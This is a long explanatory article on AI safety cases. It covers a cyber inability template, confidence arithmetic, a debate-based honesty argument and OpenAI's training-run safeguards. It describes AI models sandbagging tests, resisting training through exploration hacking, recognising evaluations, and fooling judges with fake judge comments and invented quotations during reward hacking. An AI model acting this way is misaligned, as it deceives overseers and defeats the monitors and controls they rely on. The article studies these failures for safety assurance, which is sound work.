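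With no prior evidence, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a fatality has a 91% chance of driving another million without one. If the assessor also has the 90% belief from the example above, the worst-case chance is about 99.6%. Doubling the total distance in one step would lower it to about 97%. Expanding by a tenth at a time therefore keeps the risk of each step small, but the risks add up. The initial 10% doubt about the car also still limits what the assessor can say about the whole programme.

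Waymo's driverless total rose 59%, from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026. For staged deployment to work as evidence, the new miles also have to resemble the old ones. The IIHS study covers a period when Waymo ran no driverless trips on freeways, and the cities in Waymo's own data get hardly any snow. Expanding to freeways or snowy cities would need new evidence, because a clean record on dry city streets is little evidence of how safely the cars brake on ice or merge at 65 miles per hour.

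## A safety case that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but a developer about to release a language model has no record of the serious cyberattacks the model might make possible, and cannot wait for one to accumulate. The developer could instead make an inability argument, which claims that the model isn't capable enough to help with such an attack, even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make this argument. The template comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It contains no results for a real model, so a developer would have to supply them.

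The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which labels these three parts of a safety case. Most of its arguments are decompositions, which split a claim into parts, or substitutions, which replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. A side-claim states what else must be true for an argument to work, for example that the list of parts is complete.

### From the top-level claim to a test score

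One path through the template runs as follows:

1. Deploying the AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, meaning those that use known techniques.
3. In particular, it cannot give a technical person with no security training the skills of a junior security professional for finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.
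4. With the system's help, such a person still scores below a junior professional on two sets of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. The evidence is the test results, together with an independent review of how the testers obtained them.

The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden string. A computer can grade them, because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The argument substitutes these exercises for real infrastructure. This substitution needs a side-claim that the tasks and pass marks are good enough that failing them shows the model is no threat in the real scenario.

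Novel attacks need a separate branch, because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Here the template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Taking the model offline doesn't work if the developer has published its weights, because other people can keep running their copies.

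### The attacker, the tasks and the testers' effort

The template's adversary model ranks attackers in seven levels. The technical non-expert of step 3, perhaps a data analyst, is near the bottom, with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next level is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has the same budget and one to three years of professional experience. The highest level is a well-resourced state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. An AI model provides "uplift" if it raises an attacker to a higher level. Under this definition, a model that lets an apprentice attack a thousand targets instead of ten provides no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that future work may have to cover attacks that an AI system carries out by itself.

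They recommend testing at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that a model's usefulness rises or falls for all attackers at once. But a model that makes frequent mistakes may be useless to a beginner who can't spot them, yet save an expert weeks of reading code.

To set the pass marks, the developer needs to know how well people on different rungs do on the tasks using only internet search. Experiments can measure this, but volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers, and they work under different constraints.

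The scores also depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out the model's abilities. They can improve the prompts, give the model a web browser and other tools, write software that lets it work through a long task, or fine-tune it on solved examples. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the claim. A modest effort may be enough for an attacker with few skills. If the attacker is a state, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until further work brings little gain. Even then, the state may have a private database of software weaknesses that would make its fine-tuning more effective.

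A model might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024. That judgement is harder to rely on now that models increasingly recognize safety tests.

The template therefore includes most parts of a bounded claim, but not a failure probability. Goemans and colleagues used the word "unacceptable" instead of a number because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for this kind of risk. Without a number, two reviewers can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

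### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument applies to a particular model with particular tools. Better tools can make the same model more capable, and the next model will usually be more capable too. Developers train models to program well, and finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in an argument about a different risk. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm while secretly pursuing its own aims. Some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so the company was working to increase them. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. Their review took six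 people three months at about one day a week, and appeared ten months after the model's published description. At that pace, a model's successor may be in use before outside reviewers finish checking the argument.

The strongest models of 2026 can find and exploit software weaknesses on their own. A non-expert who uses one without safeguards no longer needs an apprentice's skills, so step 3 is false for these models and the argument fails. Developers can still use the template for weaker models, and its tests can show them when the argument no longer holds for a new model.

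After that point, the developer needs to argue either that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm (a control argument) or that the model can be trusted. A control argument depends heavily on how good attackers are at getting past safeguards. A large part of the inability argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on this, because the developer assumes there are no safeguards.

### Soundness before probability

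Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to determine how far a decision-maker should believe the cyber template's inability argument before it expires. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out in *Assurance 2.0*. The method includes Rushby's proposal to make every interior step of an argument deductive. An assessor first checks the logic, then searches for defeaters, and only then considers probabilities.

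Barrett and colleagues invented some details for the branch on novel attacks. One claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

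The three periods add up to seven days only if there are no delays between them. Adding that condition as a side-claim makes the step deductive. It also gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, for example by asking what happens after a detection late on a Friday.

At the bottom of the argument, the assessor weighs the evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model fails the capture-the-flag tasks, and that a model unable to help attackers would fail them 95% of the time. After careless elicitation, a dangerous model might also fail 30% of the time. After thorough elicitation, it might fail only 2% of the time. For an assessor who starts from even odds, the same failed test then supports the claim with very different strength:

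> Careless elicitation: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

> Thorough elicitation: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02) = 98%

A defeater can challenge an argument's claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A record of the model helping with a real attack would rebut the claim. A bug in the grading software would undermine the evidence. Showing that the test tasks have little in common with real infrastructure would undercut the inference, even if the test results were accurate.

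Under Assurance 2.0, one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. The developer has to refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that this becomes circular for novel attacks. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee the attacks, but assessing the risk of imperfect monitoring requires some idea of what those attacks would do. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack that nobody predicted.

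Seven days may also be far too slow. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The external review of DeepMind's case cites this accident to show that severe harm doesn't require a skilled and stealthy attacker. The accident also shows how quickly damage can occur.

### Putting numbers on the doubts

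Goemans and colleagues had listed eight defeaters for the template. To estimate the chance that each one holds, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human experts.

| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Harm happens faster than monitoring can catch it | 71% |
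| Commercial pressure discourages a shutdown | 67% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks that suit the developer | 66% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Evaluators don't know the best ways to enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers have better training data than evaluators | 73% |
| The model hides its abilities even after fine-tuning | 19% |

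If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03%. These figures are for a template, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work to mitigate or eliminate most of the defeaters. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, so the procedure is reproducible. It is not necessarily accurate, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

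Human assessors are wary of such numbers too. The 2024 study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* interviewed 19 practitioners. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively, according to Barrett and colleagues. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number.

### Why 95% at the top needs 99.3% below

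The seven-day claim rests on seven components: the three subclaims, a side-claim about the evidence for each, and the side-claim about delays. If p₁ to p₇ are an assessor's confidence in each component, there are two simple ways to combine them:

> Product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

> Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The product of the confidences in each component is the exact overall confidence if the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower bound on overall confidence even if the components are correlated, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing.

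*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives an illustration in which the three subclaims have confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, their side-claims have 80%, 90% and 70%, and the side-claim about delays has 80%. None of these seems very low, but their product is only 17%. The doubts (the amounts by which each confidence falls short of 100%) add up to 150%, so the lower bound on overall confidence is zero.

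To find out what 95% confidence would require, give all seven components the same value p:

> Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.27%

> Sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29%

Both methods divide the permitted 5% of doubt among seven components, leaving about 0.7% for each. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment. For the claim about shutting the model down within a day, an assessor who starts by treating all success rates as equally likely would need 138 successful drills in a row to be 99.3% confident that the next one would succeed. The assessor would also have to show that the drills resembled a real emergency. A full safety case is much larger than this fragment, and with 100 components the permitted doubt would be only 0.05% each.

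With these methods, a more thorough argument can get a lower score, because every extra component adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, since the results are always very low and hardly depend on how the argument fits together. They still consider the old approach appropriate for the seven-day fragment. Detection, revision and shutdown all have to succeed on time, so doubts about them do accumulate.

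### What a second line of evidence adds

The arithmetic changes when two lines of evidence support the same claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the claim is left in doubt only where both fall short:

> Remaining doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence = 99.5%

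If every component of the seven-day claim had two independent lines of evidence of equal strength, each line would need to provide only about 91.5% confidence, because 0.085 × 0.085 is about 0.007. Evidence of that strength is far easier to imagine than the 99.3% that a single line would need to provide.

Shared errors can undo most of this gain. Suppose each component has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins both lines. Then no component can exceed 99%, and the product for all seven cannot exceed 0.99⁷, or about 93%, which is below the 95% target however good the two lines are otherwise.

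Two sources of evidence can be wrong for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest detecting new attacks by analysing criminals' online chat groups and by pooling reports from companies' security teams. Both methods would miss an attack that the victims haven't noticed and the attackers don't discuss. Similarly, a developer might test a model on automated tasks and also measure how much it helps human volunteers. If the testers have failed to draw out the model's abilities, both results will understate the risk.

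Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence by multiplying the combined figure by the assessor's confidence that the two lines of evidence are different enough. At 90% confidence, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%. This seems too harsh if independence is the only thing in doubt, because testing alone gave 95%, and a second line of evidence that adds nothing shouldn't reduce that. Using 95% for the remaining 10%, where the lines are assumed to overlap completely, gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. An assessor should state which calculation they used.

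### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. They criticize the cyber template's branch on novel attacks, which goes straight from the claim that the system poses no such risk to the evidence for it. The branch doesn't explain why monitoring and two protocols would be enough to make the claim true. Barrett and colleagues partly address this criticism in the seven-day fragment, because they had to supply the missing argument before they could assess it. Writing out the argument also showed how much the claim depends on speed.

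A broader complaint is that these safety cases begin after development has finished. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For an AI model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data. The cyber template includes audits of the developer's quality management, but only as evidence that the testing was thorough.

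Goemans and colleagues could fairly reply that they offered a proof of concept only for the decision whether to deploy, and that they said earlier decisions matter too. Filtering training data is also harder for cyber risk. A developer may be able to remove texts about weapons without making the product much worse, but it can hardly remove programming from a model it sells to programmers. Evidence about development would strengthen the case, but it may not show that the finished model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks.

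A more basic worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long warned that safety cases encourage it, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. In an extreme example, the Nimrod inquiry found that people working on the aircraft's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork. AI developers could make the same mistake by pointing to earlier models that caused no disaster.

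Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The team that examined DeepMind's case followed this advice and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the original. They concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked certain skills on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

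Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence against it but usually arrive late, so Assurance 2.0 requires authors to consider the opposite of each claim as they write. Barrett and colleagues prefer to divide the work as a court does, with developers making the strongest case they can and challengers attacking it. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

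### Alternatives

Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", the term that Haddon-Cave preferred. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They would keep the safety case and base it on a continuous process of finding and reducing hazards. They give only a basic illustration of a case that a model will not have a catastrophic impact. For each of two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, it lists the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

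Habli and other York researchers had already proposed a wider structure in 2025, the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It involves assessing the whole system in its setting instead of the model alone, and weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. For cyber risk, it would also cover the people who use the model, the systems the model can reach and the organization that has to respond when something goes wrong. The wider scope makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but adds many claims that need evidence.

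A different proposal is to check whether the decision-maker understands the safety case. A good safety case used to be a sign that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this can no longer be safely assumed when developers are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

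Under this method, the decision-maker signs a statement that they understand the argument well enough to make the decision, and supports it with something like a small safety case. They have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. A separate document covers whether each simplification in the safety case is close enough to the truth for the decision. In the cyber template, one such simplification would be using a capture-the-flag exercise as a stand-in for a power station.

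The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Having to justify their understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They designed tests for the decision-maker but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer.

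## A safety case for honesty based on debate

Once a model can cause serious harm, its developer can no longer use an inability argument and may have to argue that the model won't try. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline how such an argument might work. Their paper was the first detailed sketch of an alignment safety case, and its central evidence is theory about a training method rather than test results. They call the argument "not strong with current techniques" and use it to identify the research still needed.

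The sketch concerns a model slightly better than people at AI research. An AI company runs it as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. In a run of perhaps 12 hours, the agent does research that would take a person one or two weeks and sends back something like a paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research in a way that human reviewers would miss, for example by inventing data.

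### Training by debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on tasks too complex for people to check. One copy of a model, the defender, gives an answer and argues for it. Another copy, the critic, looks for flaws. A weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the winner, and training reinforces what the winner did.

Debate relies on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check the version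 number.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists treat human judgement as a black box that correctly answers any small enough question. Older theorems show how one untrusted machine can prove its answer to a much weaker checker, but they require someone to write the checking procedure as a program. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that researchers turned to two competing machines because nobody can write human judgement as a program.

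Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Real models don't have unlimited computing power, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a liar with unlimited power, using a fixed number of human judgements however long the task is. For a long contract, a person would read only a few sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check one of their main theorems. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check.

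All these theorems assume that the human verdicts on small questions are right. They prove that a debate reaches the answer that follows from those verdicts, so the answer can be wrong if the verdicts are.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debate takes much less computation if the debaters expand only the disputed part of an argument, but then a dishonest debater can hide the flaw. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and the defender claims that x is prime. The defender splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, so they know that one of the 100 claims is false. Finding out which one would require factoring x, which neither can do, so the critic has to guess and usually loses.

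In prover-estimator debate, the critic instead gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The defender picks a subclaim where this probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If the defender is right, it earns a reward in proportion to the error. In the example, the critic can assign 99% to every range. The defender can't find the false claim either, so it will almost certainly pick a true one. The critic's probability for that claim is only one percentage point too low, so the defender gains very little.

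The method works only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole:

> Stability: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp.

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4. A conclusion that requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 100. An honest defender whose only argument is fragile loses, so the protocol gives up some true answers for safety.

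Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the defender is right with probability above 1 − 5δ if it can settle every subclaim, the argument is stable, and training comes within δ/ρ^(d+1) of equilibrium, where d is the number of rounds. At equilibrium, the defender cannot do better against a critic that always makes its best reply. For 99.9% correct answers with ρ = 4 and five rounds, δ is 0.0002 and the permitted gap from equilibrium is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The conditions on subclaims and stability may each fail for no more than about one question in 20 million.

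An earlier version of this theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and became co-authors on the July 2026 revision. A safety case that relied on the original proof would have had an undetected gap.

Those three and a colleague have since designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has the critic pick subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, which is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a random pick from the 66 finds one of these about a quarter of the time. The debate then moves to the chosen paper and repeats the process. After five rounds, the chance that every pick was a false subclaim is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024.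 About 3,070 repetitions would catch a lying defender with 95% probability, whereas checking every branch would take 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, judgements. If the defender instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake would change the result, and the critic can win by pointing out that the argument is too fragile.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type that treats human judgement as a black box can work with substantially fewer judgements.

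Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single model can prove its answer to a judge who spot-checks it, if a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. Their method needs an exact description of the computation in advance, which is rarely available for a research question.

### The four claims

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts as an error. Their argument has four main claims:

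1. Training has brought the model close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

### The model has learned to debate well

A proof supports part of this claim by showing that good strategies exist in which the critic needs only moderately more computing power than the defender. However, the proof uses the true answers to construct the critic's strategy. Developers won't have those answers, so the proof doesn't show that training will find the strategy. Developers can see that the model's score has stopped improving, but the model may have settled on mediocre play.

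The score could also stop improving because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, if the critic never points out a certain kind of sabotage, it is never rewarded for pointing it out. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) provides the first evidence that models can resist training in this way, and that simple forms of this resistance are detectable.

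Buhl and colleagues want evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. One idea is to freeze the defender and keep training the critic. If the defender's reward hardly falls, that suggests the defender was already playing well, though the critic could hold back during the extra training too. They don't know how to get a reliable guarantee, so they assume this part of the claim. They argue that the problem is at least well defined, because developers can look for missed reward without defining scheming.

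### Good debaters are mostly honest

To support this claim, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, in which a judge assesses every possible branch of argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one branch. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which shows who the better player is even though it covers only one possible sequence of moves. The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports the step from debate to M.

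The safety case assumes that M itself gives true answers. Researchers often know from experience that an idea won't work but can't give a step-by-step argument for why. A dishonest defender could also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for stability blank.

The judge's systematic mistakes matter most, because random ones tend to cancel out over many debates. If judges consistently prefer confident answers, for example, training will reward confidence. The sketch proposes measuring such errors in trial debates on questions with known answers, but the results may not hold for other questions. It also proposes using a model that imitates human judges, which could do so inaccurately.

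### Honesty continues in deployment

A model might behave well in training and differently afterwards. In the sketch, developers therefore keep training the model during deployment, using debates to assess every answer and action and updating the model after every k decisions. The claim that good behaviour will continue rests more on this procedure than on evidence, and it fails if either of the first two claims fails. The approach partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that alignment safety cases neglect the rest of a system's life.

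Continuous training limits the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to the order of

> Lk√T + Lε′T

where L is the most that one decision can cost and T is the number of decisions. Take L = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1%, and ignore constant factors. After 10,000 decisions, the first term averages 1 per decision, which is the worst possible loss, so the bound gives no assurance at all. After 100 million decisions, it averages 0.01. The second term adds 0.001 per decision however long training continues. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic: it becomes useful only in the long run, and only if training gets close to equilibrium.

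### A few errors cannot cause a disaster

The error rate is also an average that counts all errors equally. If an agent does 10,000 routine tasks with an error rate of 0.1%, and each error wastes a day of work, the company loses about ten days. But the agent might also be given one task on which an error would be catastrophic, such as deciding whether a more powerful model is safe to release. An agent that gets every routine task right and this one wrong has an error rate of about 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, and retraining it afterwards would not undo the harm.

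For this reason, the sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues call the required number Z and assume that every error is as harmful as possible. To show that Z is large enough, they use expert judgement about how sabotage might work, followed by a calculation.

The calculation depends on how errors cluster. Suppose Z is 10, a run has 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that makes ten errors in one run out of ten, and none in the others, has the same error rate. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could decide at random in each run whether to sabotage that run. The sketch adds a further check, in which a separately trained copy debates the finished paper several times and developers use the paper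 only if it passes every time.

Correct statements can also do harm. Buhl and colleagues worry about papers that are subtly misleading without being false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can disclose harmful information in the transcript.

For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to screen possible actions before the agent takes one, or finding the situations in which a model would misbehave. They are "far from confident" that either would work.

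### Experiments with weaker judges

In experiments up to 2024, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and compared debate with a version in which the model defended its answer unopposed. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues note that their study tests only one prerequisite of the safety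 case.

The safety case also depends on debate working as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers.

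This is encouraging, but it does not show that winning debaters are honest. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Progress also levelled off after about 40% of training, with a quarter of the answers still wrong. Many of those problems may have been too hard, but a score that has stopped improving is weak evidence of a low error rate.

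### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people's existing mistakes. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known technologies, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

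Debate can reduce systematic error, but the human judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The safety case would need much better judgement, although its judges would answer narrower questions. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A safety case that replaces people with a model therefore cannot assume that results for human judges apply to the model.

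Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, and choosing the number and type of judges more carefully. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

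## Company safety cases and risk reports in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet complete the safety case that the debate sketch describes, but AI companies still have to decide whether to train and release their next models. Two of them have begun to write down their reasons. OpenAI issued guidelines in September 2026 for a safety argument that a team should write before a large training run. Anthropic publishes risk reports that estimate how much danger its existing models pose.

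### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that no such run on its most capable models should continue without structured safety documentation. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists the three technical layers that the document must cover:

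- Alignment training: people and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for flawed tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model notices that it is being tested and adapts its behaviour.
- Containment: the team secures the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the model runs, along with the computers that host it, and keeps attacking both to find weaknesses. It stores records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
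- Monitoring: monitors have to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and staff have to acknowledge a high-priority alert by a deadline. If nobody does, the run pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. After that, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

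If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 94% of the time. But they all read the same document, work for the same company and know what a delay would cost it, so the real figure is probably lower. The dissenting report should help, because its author sets out to find fault. The veto also doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

Two other rules cover safety cases that go wrong. The company must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security hole, might invalidate the case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such a record, an otherwise sound safety case for one model could rely on data from a misaligned one.

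The guidelines partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin only after development has finished. But OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star", and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engineer who has certified one airliner can predict most of what the next will do, but a more capable model may behave in ways that no earlier model did, so evidence carries over less well from one safety case to the next.

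### What was in force by November

OpenAI began tightening its controls before it wrote the guidelines. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Until that summer, its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitors check a model's internal activity at every token and add about 20% to the cost of the computing they monitor.

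OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the safeguards then in use. They differ across three stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains in detail:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, misuse classifiers, monitoring |
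| External deployment | Public use | Alignment, misuse classifiers, later investigation |

Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers assess both the model and the safeguards. The safety argument is hardest to make for the move to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. In internal deployment, the same model gets access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely much more on alignment. Reviewers therefore have to use evidence from the isolated stage to support a claim about a very different setting, and that evidence is weaker if the model can recognize tests. One check at this point replays records of real coding work, which should be harder for a model to recognize as a test than an invented scenario.

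OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to either establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work.

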